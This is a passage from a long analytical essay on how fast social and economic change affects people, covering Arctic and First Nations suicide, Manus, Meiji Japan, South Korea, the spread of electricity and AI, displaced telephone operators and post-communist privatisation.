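That comes to about 120 of the 196 bands. Differences in band size would raise the number, because very small bands are especially likely to have no suicides. A band without a suicide in five years may therefore have been no safer than the others.

The follow-up chapter states that over 90% of the suicides in the first period occurred in less than 10% of the bands. This can't be right, because if 85 bands each had at least one of the 97 deaths, the worst-affected tenth could have had no more than about a third of the deaths. The chapter gives a similar figure for the second period, 90% in 12% of bands, which, if correct, is far more concentrated than chance would produce. Better evidence against chance is that mostly the same communities had high or low rates in both periods.

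The absence of suicides in communities with all six markers is also weak evidence, because it could have occurred by chance in a small population. If 500 young people lived in these communities, the expected number of suicides over five years at the average First Nations rate would be 2.7, with a 7% chance of none. With 200 young people, the chance of none would be about 34%.

The self-government result is harder to dismiss. A rate of 18 per 100,000 a year among 2,201 young people over five years amounts to two deaths. At average risk, there would have been about 12, and the odds of two or fewer would be roughly 1 in 3,000 if the deaths were independent. Suicides tend to cluster, and self-government was the strongest of six markers, so the true odds are less extreme. Luck still seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

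But the communities may have differed before they gained control. A community with fewer people grieving or in crisis has more energy for land claims and negotiations, and a government may be readier to hand over services where problems are small. Chandler and Lalonde recognised this risk with child services, so they also compared the share of children in care. It was slightly lower in communities without suicides, at 1.1% compared with 1.4%.

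Remoteness may also explain part of the apparent benefit of local control over police and fire services. Chandler and Lalonde measured this control largely by whether a community owned its own fire-fighting equipment, which small, distant communities often needed anyway. In the first period, the youth suicide rate was 78 in remote communities and 147 in those classed as urban.

The second study can't remove these doubts, since a lasting difference between communities would affect both periods. A better test would be to check whether each band's suicide rate fell, relative to similar bands, after it gained control of a service. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that an unknown third factor could explain the relationship.

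The Arctic evidence also suggests that self-government and language survival are not enough to prevent suicide. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, but its suicide rate kept rising through the 1980s. Most participants in Bjerregaard and Larsen's health surveys chose to answer in Greenlandic, so the language had survived while suicide became common. Self-government and language may still offer some protection. The young people who died in the 1980s had spent most of their childhood before home rule, and rates might have been even higher if the language had been lost. Hicks and colleagues add that the six markers don't suit Inuit communities, because Inuit self-government is mostly regional and language use varies little between communities in the same region.

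### Weighing the explanations

Colonial treatment and childhood trauma together fit the Arctic evidence best. They can explain the delay between settlement and the rise in suicide, the high risk among those raised in town, and the importance of abuse and drinking in individual cases. Hicks and colleagues warn that colonial rule alone can't explain why some people under it died by suicide and others didn't. Childhood experience explains part of that difference. However, no study has traced the whole sequence from a government decision to a parent's drinking to a child's suicide.

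Poverty probably contributes as well. The *National Inuit Suicide Prevention Strategy* from Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit in Canada, lists income and housing among the conditions that affect suicide risk. The researcher Marc Stevenson blamed the rise in suicide among Canadian Inuit on the collapse of the sealskin market in the 1980s. The lost income may have made things worse, but the rate in Nunavut had already risen from 10 to over 40 by 1979.

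In British Columbia, a combined measure of bands' social and economic conditions had a correlation of only .11 with suicide, too low to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence that poverty does not affect suicide, because almost all the bands were poor and a single death could greatly change a small band's suicide rate, so a real effect would be hard to detect. Chandler and Lalonde write that wholesale economic reform would be almost guaranteed to reduce suicide, but that governments are unlikely to choose it.

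Restricting access to lethal means can save lives, because access affects whether a person survives a crisis. But access is a less convincing explanation for the long rise in suicide. In Greenland, the overall rate remained high over five decades even though the means people used changed considerably. Seidler and colleagues do think a shift towards more lethal means explains part of the rise among women.

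The speed of the change may have made all of this worse. Parents had little time to learn how to raise children in a settlement, and the new economy arrived before hunters could finish their working lives. But communities that changed at a similar pace suffered to different degrees, which suggests that there is no one fixed limit on how much change a community can absorb in a given time. In Nunavut, the highest community suicide rate from 1999 to 2014 was 6.8 times the lowest. Small numbers exaggerate that gap, but chance alone would rarely put 10 of the 12 communities with the highest rates in 1999–2003 in the same region. In northern Quebec, the Cree have a far lower suicide rate than their Inuit neighbours, although the two peoples share a land claim.

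There could still be a speed limit if each community has its own, or if some of these places changed more slowly than others. Nobody has measured the pace of change well enough to rule this out. But if the limit varies so much, predicting the harm would require knowing not only the pace but also what people lost, how the authorities treated them and what support their families had.

The delay makes such harm easy to miss. In 1971, when most Canadian Inuit had already moved into settlements, their suicide rate was still close to that of other Canadians. An official who checked the figures that year could reasonably have concluded that Inuit had adapted.

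## Societies that changed fast under their own direction

The history of the Arctic settlements can't show how people would cope with equally fast change they had chosen, although lower suicide rates in British Columbia communities with more local control hint that they might do better. Some societies have changed very fast under their own leaders. Villagers in the Manus islands of Papua New Guinea reorganised their lives within about seven years, Japan built a modern state in a generation, and South Korea went from poverty to wealth in about forty years. None collapsed, so they are the best historical evidence against a low general limit on how fast societies can change. But the changes did harm in all three, often to people who had not made the decisions.

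### Manus between 1928 and 1953

The American anthropologist Margaret Mead first worked in Manus in 1928, among seafaring people who lived in stilt houses above lagoons. According to *Paliau Movement* (Smith, 2025), relatives financed every marriage through large exchanges of food and valuables, which left couples in debt for years. Each household kept the skull of a recently dead kinsman, and people believed his ghost punished unpaid debts and sexual misconduct with illness.

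During the Second World War the Japanese drove out the Australians who governed the islands, and in 1944 the Americans drove out the Japanese. About a million American troops then passed through a place with 13,000 to 14,000 inhabitants, according to Worsley (1957), in *Margaret Mead*. That is roughly 70 soldiers for every islander. The islanders saw goods in quantities they had never imagined. According to *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith, 2021), many islanders also saw black soldiers operating powerful machines and took this as evidence that they could live like this too.

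In October 1946 Paliau Maloat, who had been the highest-ranking indigenous member of the colonial police, came home with a programme called the New Way. He wanted three often hostile groups to live together in larger villages. He also wanted to abolish hereditary ranks and marriage exchanges and make men and women equal. About 5,000 people joined his movement. When Mead returned in 1953, the first man to greet her party wore a necktie and leather shoes. The seafarers had moved ashore into orderly rows of houses, and they met twice a day and voted on everything from fishing trips to child care.

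In *New Lives for Old* (1956), Mead concluded that people adjust better when they exchange one whole pattern of life for another than when they change it piece by piece. Marriage debts show why this could be true. A young man who refused to pay while others still paid would disgrace himself and lose his relatives' help. If a whole village stops the exchanges together, nobody loses standing, and wages that used to go to the elders can go into a common fund. Economists later debated whether post-communist countries should reform everything at once, which is a similar question. If Mead was right, slowing a change down can make it harder, because people spend longer trying to meet two sets of obligations.

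### What the villagers kept from Mead

The New Way was less orderly than it looked. In February 1947 a man named Wapei prophesied that the dead would return within days and bring all the wealth white people enjoyed. Villagers stopped fishing and gardening, shook violently and threw their possessions into the sea. Some destroyed their canoes. Wapei had asked his brothers to behead him if he was wrong, and when the dead didn't come on the promised Sunday or the next, one brother did. The episode, which people called the Noise, spread along the coast and ended in less than three months.

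Mead treated the Noise as an anomaly. Her research assistant Theodore Schwartz, who stayed on after she left in December 1953, came to disagree. In March 1954, he and his colleague Lenora Shargo discovered that people in two villages, one of them Mead's own, were holding séances to prepare for the return of the dead. The participants had kept the séances secret from Mead. Paliau stopped the séances that May, partly because he feared that the colonial administration would refuse to create a larger elected council. Schwartz kept studying the movement for four decades, and Smith concludes from this research that hopes of a miracle were probably essential to Paliau's success.

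The Noise and the later séances are poor evidence that people had reached a limit on how much change they could absorb, though Toffler might have seen the Noise as a symptom of future shock. Many participants wanted change to come faster than Paliau's step-by-step programme allowed. Schwartz also found that participation in the séances followed existing social divisions, and that neither material circumstances nor psychological differences could explain who took part.

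They do weaken Mead's claim that Manus had replaced its whole way of life. People had changed their houses, clothes, marriages and government within a few years, but many still expected wealth and health to come from the dead. Worsley also points out that Mead never explained what changing a "whole pattern" would mean in practice, and that few other communities will experience an invasion on that scale. She also had no comparison group of similar islands that changed gradually, so she could not show that gradual change would have turned out worse.

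Kais (1998), in *Contemporary Piliau Movement*, writes that the movement lost momentum once Paliau was busy as president of a new local council. He later won two terms in the territory's parliament, lost his seat in 1972 and was leading a religious movement when he died. Many people in Manus still credit him with teaching them to organise beyond the clan and village.

### Japan after 1868

American warships forced Japan to open to foreigners in 1854, after centuries of near isolation. In 1868 rebels overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled since the 1600s, and took power in the name of Emperor Meiji. In 1871 they abolished the domains of the regional lords. They made elementary school compulsory in 1872, and in 1873 they introduced conscription and a new land tax.

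In 1871 Japan's new rulers sent about a hundred officials and students abroad for two years on the Iwakura Mission to look for models to follow. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports that the government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked for about four years each, or 9,506 years in total. A purchasing agent had earlier advised bringing home "a live machine", meaning a foreign teacher, as well as "a dead machine".

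Many parents in Japan at first refused to send their children to the new schools. In 1874, 40% of boys and 15% of girls attended, but by 1890 enrolment had reached 91% and 72%. The land tax paid for much of this. By 1884 Japan was collecting eight times as much tax per person as China.

### Putting foreign technology into Japanese

Schooling was little use to a would-be manufacturer who had no technical books to read. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could have found 71 technical books.

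Japanese had no words for many of the machines that translators needed to describe. The founder of Japan's first cotton-spinning mill had to wait a year while someone translated an English manual into Dutch, which he could read. Government scholars therefore began by compiling dictionaries. They built new words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for "telegraph". The number of new words entering Japanese rose from about 100 a year before the 1860s to more than 1,000 a year after a large dictionary appeared in 1871. Government employees made up 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890.

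To test whether this helped industry, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had most to learn. They compared the words in English technical manuals for each industry with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If B lists how heavily the patents use each word, and M does the same for an industry's manuals, the similarity between them is

(B · M) / (|B| × |M|)

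The top line multiplies the two weights for each word and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the length of the lists. If the only words were "spindle" and "hearth", with weights of 4 and 1 in the patents, a yarn manual with weights of 3 and 0 would score 0.97, and a charcoal manual with weights of 0 and 3 would score 0.24. Real scores are much lower because they use the full vocabulary. Yarn scored highest at 0.146, and charcoal scored about 0.007.

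From the early 1880s to just before 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher, with a range of uncertainty from about 6 to 19 points. Productivity in those industries grew 1.2 points a year faster, a difference of about 35% over 25 years. The result held when the researchers left out textiles, metals or sales to the rest of Asia.

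Places with few technical books in their own language had the opposite pattern, with slower export growth in the industries that had most to learn. Where people spoke English, French, German or Italian, how much an industry had to learn had almost no relation to its export growth, still a clearly better result than in the places with few books. Japan resembled the places with few books until the 1880s. Manufactures stayed at about a quarter of its exports from 1868 to 1883, then rose to around 60% by 1896.

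This timing makes translation a plausible cause, since earlier reforms had produced no such jump. But the first children to go through the new schools were reaching working age in the same years, and the industries with the most to learn from British patents may also have had the most use for literate workers. Juhász and colleagues regard technical books as necessary but not sufficient. Japan changed most of its main institutions within seven years, but the link between patents and export growth didn't turn clearly positive until the 1890s, more than twenty years after the new government took power.

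### Who paid for Japan's reforms

A small group of Japanese men directed the country's transformation, and farmers paid for most of it through the land tax. The conscription decree of 1873 described military service as a "blood tax", and some villagers feared that officials would literally take their blood. Rioters attacked officials and schools that year. After large protests against the land tax in 1876, the government cut the rate from 3% of the land's value to 2.5%.

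The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, lost even more. By the end of 1876 the government had ended their monopoly on arms, their stipends and their right to wear swords in public. In 1877 Saigō Takamori, who had helped bring the government to power, led samurai from the Satsuma region in a rebellion. The new conscript army took about eight months to defeat them, and more than 10,000 people died. The rebels' loss of income, rank and purpose explains their revolt at least as well as the speed of reform does. A slower reform might have let older samurai keep their stipends for life, but it would also have given opponents more time to organise.

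Japan's later militarism is harder to attribute to the pace of reform. Under the 1889 constitution, the armed forces answered to the emperor and were largely outside the control of elected politicians. In 1931 army officers seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. The Meiji leaders had taken the idea of an independent military command partly from Prussia, so they copied a serious fault along with a working model. Some of the worst harm was to people outside Japan, including Koreans, who were under Japanese colonial rule from 1910 to 1945.

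### South Korea's compressed modernity

Park Chung Hee, the general who took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, had trained at the Japanese army's academy and admired the Meiji reforms. Juhász and colleagues describe how his government funded research institutes that selected foreign technologies and adapted them for Korean companies. The number of researchers in government institutes rose from 2,135 in 1965 to 5,628 in 1970. The table gives rounded official figures for what followed.

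| | 1960 | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in US dollars of the time | 160 | 12,500 | 35,000 |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 55 | 74 | 83.5 |
| Children per woman | 6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Suicides per 100,000 people a year | No reliable figure | 11 | 27 |

Income per person rose roughly thirtyfold after adjusting for inflation. Life expectancy rose by nearly thirty years, which is evidence against the idea that fast change generally makes people ill.

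The sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup calls this experience "compressed modernity", meaning that economic, political, social and cultural changes that took centuries in Europe happened within a few decades. ICAS's *The Logic of Compressed Modernity* lists the costs he sees, including conflict between generations, overloaded families and very high suicide rates. According to The Korea Society's *Korea's Compressed Modernity and Its Risks*, Chang argues that the same strategies produced both the growth and the hazards.

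For decades the South Korean state concentrated on industry and relied on families to look after old people. Families then shrank and moved to the cities, while the national pension scheme began only in 1988, too late for many people to build up much of a pension. Around 2010 the suicide rate among people over 80 was above 100 per 100,000, more than three times the national rate. The harm arose because one part of society changed much faster than another that people depended on. An earlier pension could have reduced it without slowing economic growth.

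In the financial crisis of 1997, companies collapsed, the government accepted a rescue from the International Monetary Fund, and unemployment rose from below 3% to 7% in a year. The suicide rate jumped from about 13 in 1997 to 18 in 1998. It fell to about 14 by 2000, then climbed to nearly 32 in 2011. The crisis probably caused the first jump. It may also have contributed to the later rise, because employers used more insecure contracts afterwards, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the rate fell in between.

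South Korea's suicide rate in 1995 was not unusual for a rich country, although older records probably missed some deaths. If rapid growth had directly driven people to suicide, the rate should have been high during the decades of fastest growth. A delayed effect remains possible, as in the Arctic. Rapid industrialisation can't be the only reason for low fertility, since Italy industrialised over a much longer period and Italian women have only about 1.2 children each. But South Korea's fertility rate is lower than almost any other country's, so the pace of change may have made the fall worse.

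### What the three had in common

| | Manus | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working model to copy | American forces and colonial institutions | Britain, the United States, France and Germany | Japan and the United States |
| Authority to reorganise | Paliau and the village meetings | A new central government | A military-led government |
| Investment in learning | Little formal training | Schools, translators and foreign teachers | Schools and research institutes |
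| Choice over order and timing | Fairly wide after 1946, within colonial rule | Wide, after a forced opening | Wide until the 1997 crisis |

These cases are well known partly because they succeeded, so the conditions they share don't guarantee success. China in the 1950s had the Soviet Union as a model, a powerful government and control over timing. It also invested in learning, and Juhász and colleagues find that the number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s. Yet the average income in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise within a few years, had caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the leadership punished people who pointed this out. A government's authority to move fast is very dangerous when nobody can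 report that a policy is failing. Japan's government, by contrast, cut its land tax when farmers protested.

### Going first with AI

No society has yet adapted to transformative AI, so no country can send a delegation to learn from one that has, as Japan did with the Iwakura Mission when it was modernizing. Mead made a similar point about technology in general in a lecture that Time's *Margaret Mead Today* describes. She thought technological change had left young people with no one to model themselves on, and compared them to the children of pioneers in a wilderness.

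Copying a model from elsewhere saves time because someone else has already made the mistakes. Suppose a reform takes five years to show whether it works, and one design in three works. A country that tries one design after another will need 15 years on average to find a good one, while a country that can copy a successful design needs five. But if nine countries try different designs at the same time, and their chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed within five years. Governments could therefore make up for some of the missing experience by trying different policies and publishing the results, including the failures. Occupations and cities that adopt AI early could also serve as partial models.

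Learning from other countries or from trials works only if the lessons stay useful. Japan was learning technology already decades old, and British patents from before 1852 still predicted which Japanese industries would grow after 1880. If a school system spends five years testing how pupils should use an AI tutor, that tutor may no longer exist when the test ends. Lessons about how to train teachers or compensate displaced workers should last longer than lessons about a particular product.

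Investment in learning is the easiest of the conditions to reproduce. AI can translate and explain technical material in many languages at very little cost, which took the Meiji government decades. But people still need enough knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, and they can learn some skills only by working alongside someone who has them.

Most governments have the authority to reorganise their own schools, taxes and pensions, but few have much authority over the companies that develop the most capable AI, which are concentrated in the United States and China. In this respect, a smaller country is closer to Manus in 1944 than to Japan in 1868, because the technology will arrive whatever the country decides.

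Such a country may still be able to choose the order in which it changes its institutions. For example, it could set up income support before employers automate on a large scale, whereas South Korea built its pension system after families had changed.

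## How economies take up new technology and move workers

In most countries, employers rather than governments decide when to adopt a new technology. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first use to ordinary use across an economy, has often taken decades. If AI spreads as slowly, people may have much longer to adapt than the pace of new models suggests. But even when a technology spreads slowly, individual workers can lose their jobs to it suddenly.

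### Why factories gained late from electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century, according to Paul David's "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). David and Wright's "General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity" (1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

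A steam-powered factory typically had a large engine that turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The walls had to be strong enough to hold up this equipment, and a change in one department could mean shutting down the whole plant. At first, owners added electric motors to the old arrangement. In a "group drive", each motor turned a section of shaft that still drove a group of machines, so the building and the work changed little.

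The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and stop one department while the others kept running. Electric drive also saved energy, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers it more important that factories could produce more with the same capital and labour. Few owners wanted to replace a factory that still worked, so many waited until they needed a new one.

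Productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright credit other changes as well as electricity. Large regional utilities had made power cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had helped to raise industrial wages by 50 to 70% relative to prices, which gave employers a reason to use labour more efficiently.

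The telephone company AT&T took even longer to automate a single task. It needed nearly a century to replace the operators who connected calls by hand, although inventors had built mechanical switches in the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Nearly every other activity in the company depended on how operators worked, so AT&T could not change their work without changing those activities too.

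*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster. The average includes poor countries, and it measures when a technology arrived rather than when most people had it. By that standard, AI has already arrived almost everywhere, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can usually open a chatbot. Over the past two centuries, arrival times in rich and poor countries have converged, while the gap in how heavily they use a technology has widened. For AI, how heavily a country uses it is therefore more informative than when it arrived.

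### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but over decades. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
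|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Radiology illustrates the gap between what AI can do and its effect on jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks that a machine can take over one by one.

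In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, so employers, users and governments have many chances to shape the outcome, and how fast capabilities improve matters less. They expect slow effects even if models improve quickly, so a breakthrough would not count against their view. When other researchers asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025.

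The argument's weakest assumption is that risks arise only once a technology is widely used. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous before then. AI companies can also adopt their own models without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already speeding up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 view that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement therefore looks less secure. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

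None of this shows that ordinary employers will adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. Evidence of slow adoption by businesses supports only the economic argument.

The comparison with electricity may also overstate the delay. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office can start using AI through software it already has. But rewriting job descriptions, contracts and rules about who is responsible for mistakes could still take years.

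### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Firms' expectations have been fairly accurate before. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with this, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

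In *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses the same survey, the figures for 9 August range from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest. Most firms are small, so the overall share had probably risen by only a few percentage points since December. If the length of task AI can handle kept doubling every four months, it quadrupled over the same period.

Census Bureau figures on firms' AI use from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones. The Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions", which covers much more. A chart that joined the two series would show a jump caused partly by the change in wording. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

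Individuals have moved faster than firms. Allen reports that about 41% of people in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. One reason for the gap is that large firms use AI more and employ more people. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI at the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Another reason is that some workers use AI when their employer has not formally adopted it.

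These figures count any use, however small. To see whether firms had reorganised their work, Bonney and colleagues asked firms where they used AI and what it did. Of the firms that used it, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, so only about 8% of all firms (43% of 18%) used it in four or more. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped workers with their tasks and did not replace any tasks or create new ones. Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. Many firms seem to have adopted AI without reorganising their work, like the factory owner who attached a motor to the old shaft.

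According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to have cut jobs. Use by individual workers had no significant link with job cuts once the analysis accounted for these two measures. This is only a correlation, and firms that already wanted to shrink may have invested in AI for that reason. About 10% of the firms surveyed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. Still, the small number of job losses so far is weak evidence about what will happen when more firms reorganise.

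The difference between any use and deep use also affects productivity. Narayanan cites earlier figures in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. He gives the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that AI made people about 25% more productive while they were using it:

gain = share of hours × 25%

If people used AI for a fifth of their working hours and were 25% more productive during those hours, overall productivity would rise by 5%. Reorganising work could also increase the 25% gain, as reorganising factories increased the gains from new technology there.

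The 2026 data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of firms fairly well, but individuals have taken up AI much faster than "decades" would suggest. Electrification raised productivity only after a long delay, but the surge then spread across almost every industry within about ten years. If AI follows the same course, a long period of small effects could end in rapid change.

### What happened to the telephone operators

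AT&T automated slowly, but operators lost their jobs suddenly because the company usually switched all the telephones in a small city at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used such differences in timing to study what happened to the women who worked as operators. When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators there immediately fell by 50 to 80%.

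Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart, since many had changed their surnames when they married. They compared operators in cities that had switched against both operators elsewhere and similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. They also looked at young women who entered the labour market after the operators' jobs had gone.

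| | Women who were already operators | Young women who came later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | About 7 percentage points lower for those over 25, with a smaller and less certain drop for younger women | No clear change |
| Other work | Few found other jobs in the telephone industry | More became secretaries or waitresses |
| Typical pay in their occupation | Lost most of an 8% advantage over similar women | About 1% lower |

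The older operators had the most to lose because they were the most likely to have made a career of the job. Operators who kept working were also about ten percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. AT&T had publicly discussed retraining, but according to Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, very few of the women later held other jobs in the industry. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, often after a period of unemployment and for lower wages.

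The finding that later generations kept their employment rate rests on an imprecise estimate. The switch to dial telephones lowered the share of young women working as operators by about 0.7 percentage points. The estimated change in their overall employment rate was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the estimate alone can't rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth of other occupations makes that unlikely. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5.

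### Towns that recovered without their workers

American towns hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s followed a similar pattern. The rise in imports levelled off around 2010, but David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in "On the Persistence of the China Shock" (2021) that the most exposed areas still had lower employment rates and income per person in 2019. Few people had moved away, whereas in textbook models people leave a depressed area for places with more jobs until wages and employment even out.

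In 2025 the three economists and two colleagues published "Places versus People", which used records that followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but hardly any of the recovery came from former factory workers changing industries. The new jobs, mostly in health care, education, shops and hospitality, went largely to people who had been too young to work when the shock began and to immigrants taking their first American job. Former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings.

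Statistics about a place may not show what happened to the people who worked there. A town that loses 1,000 factory jobs and gains 1,100 in clinics and restaurants has more jobs than before, even if none of the factory workers got one. Its employment rate can still be low because the population has grown.

This research shows how long the damage lasted, but it can't show how much of the damage came from the speed of the job losses. The most exposed areas lost more jobs than other areas in the same years, so their losses were both larger and faster. An area that lost as many factory jobs, but over forty years, would be a better comparison.

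### Wages during British industrialisation

Britain's Industrial Revolution unfolded over decades, yet many workers waited a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then caught up over the rest of the century. Allen called the earlier period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's factory workers in the 1840s. He argued that the new industries needed a great deal of capital, which raised profits at the expense of wages until investment met that need.

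Other historians dispute both the size of the pause and its cause. To calculate real wages, they have to estimate what workers bought and what it cost. Gregory Clark's price series, for example, gives faster wage growth. War with France, poor harvests and a growing population, none of which were caused by machines, also affected living standards.

Nicholas Crafts raised a different objection in 2022. If Allen's two figures used the same prices, workers' share of output would have fallen by almost a quarter:

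1.12 / 1.46 ≈ 0.77

Food and other things workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. Wages roughly kept pace with output per worker when measured against the prices of the goods workers made, and Crafts concluded that labour's share of national income had changed little. Workers still waited decades for a large improvement in what they could buy. Crafts argues that modest productivity growth and relative prices explain this wait better than a shift of income from workers to the owners of machines.

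Average wages also reveal little about the people whose trades disappeared. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 in 1850, and their earnings had already dropped steeply. Although the change took decades, it still ruined people who could not easily start again. Many older weavers stayed at their looms while their children went into the factories.

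### Fast and slow privatisation

Post-communist countries are a better test of the effects of speed, because many of them made the same kind of change at different rates. In the early 1990s their governments began transferring thousands of state companies to private owners. Some gave away most large companies within about two years, while others sold them gradually. In Russia, which privatized quickly, men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994.

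David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) compared death rates among working-age men in post-communist countries between 1989 and 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state companies within two years, using vouchers or giveaways to managers and workers. After adjusting for several other differences between countries, they found that death rates rose by about 13% with mass privatisation. Male unemployment also rose sharply, which suggested how privatisation might have led to deaths. They found no clear association between mass privatisation and death rates in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to an organisation such as a church, union or sports club.

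The Czech Republic privatised fast without a mortality crisis, while men's life expectancy fell in Belarus even though it privatised slowly. These cases count against any simple rule that fast reform raises death rates, but they don't show what would have happened in either country at a different pace.

Critics thought the average effect was an artefact of the method. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach (2010) found that the effect disappeared when they recalculated which countries counted as mass privatisers, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, or took account of each country's existing trend in mortality. They also found no sign that deaths rose more in Russian regions that privatised more. Christopher Gerry and colleagues also questioned the original analysis.

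Alcohol is another possible explanation for the rise in deaths in the early 1990s. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had reduced deaths in the late 1980s, and some of the men it saved probably died when the restrictions ended and alcohol became cheap again. Deaths would then have risen even without privatisation.

Azarova and colleagues (2017) avoided some of these problems by comparing Russian towns, which had all been through the end of the campaign and the collapse of the Soviet Union. They chose 20 towns that each depended on one main industry and interviewed residents about the lives and deaths of their relatives. The death rate among working-age men was about 13% higher in towns that had privatised fast than in towns that had privatised slowly, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 26%.

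This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but the lower end of the range is close to zero. Officials did not choose the fast towns at random, so those towns may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Relatives also had to remember events from up to two decades earlier, and families whose members had all died or moved away could not take part. On the other hand, the researchers adjusted for drinking, which would have hidden part of the harm if fast privatisation led men to drink more.

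Very fast privatisation seems more likely than not to have caused some deaths in Russia, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In a one-industry town, the main employer often ran housing, clinics and nurseries as well as paying wages. Speed probably did harm because the town had no time to find replacements when new owners quickly cut jobs or services. A slower transfer could have given towns more time, but the government could also have done so by first taking over the clinics and setting up unemployment insurance.

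### Call centres and first jobs

Call centres are one of the first places to look for large effects of AI on jobs, because chatbots can answer many of the questions their staff handle. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

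In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Like the telephone operators, many of these workers adjusted by moving but ended up worse off.

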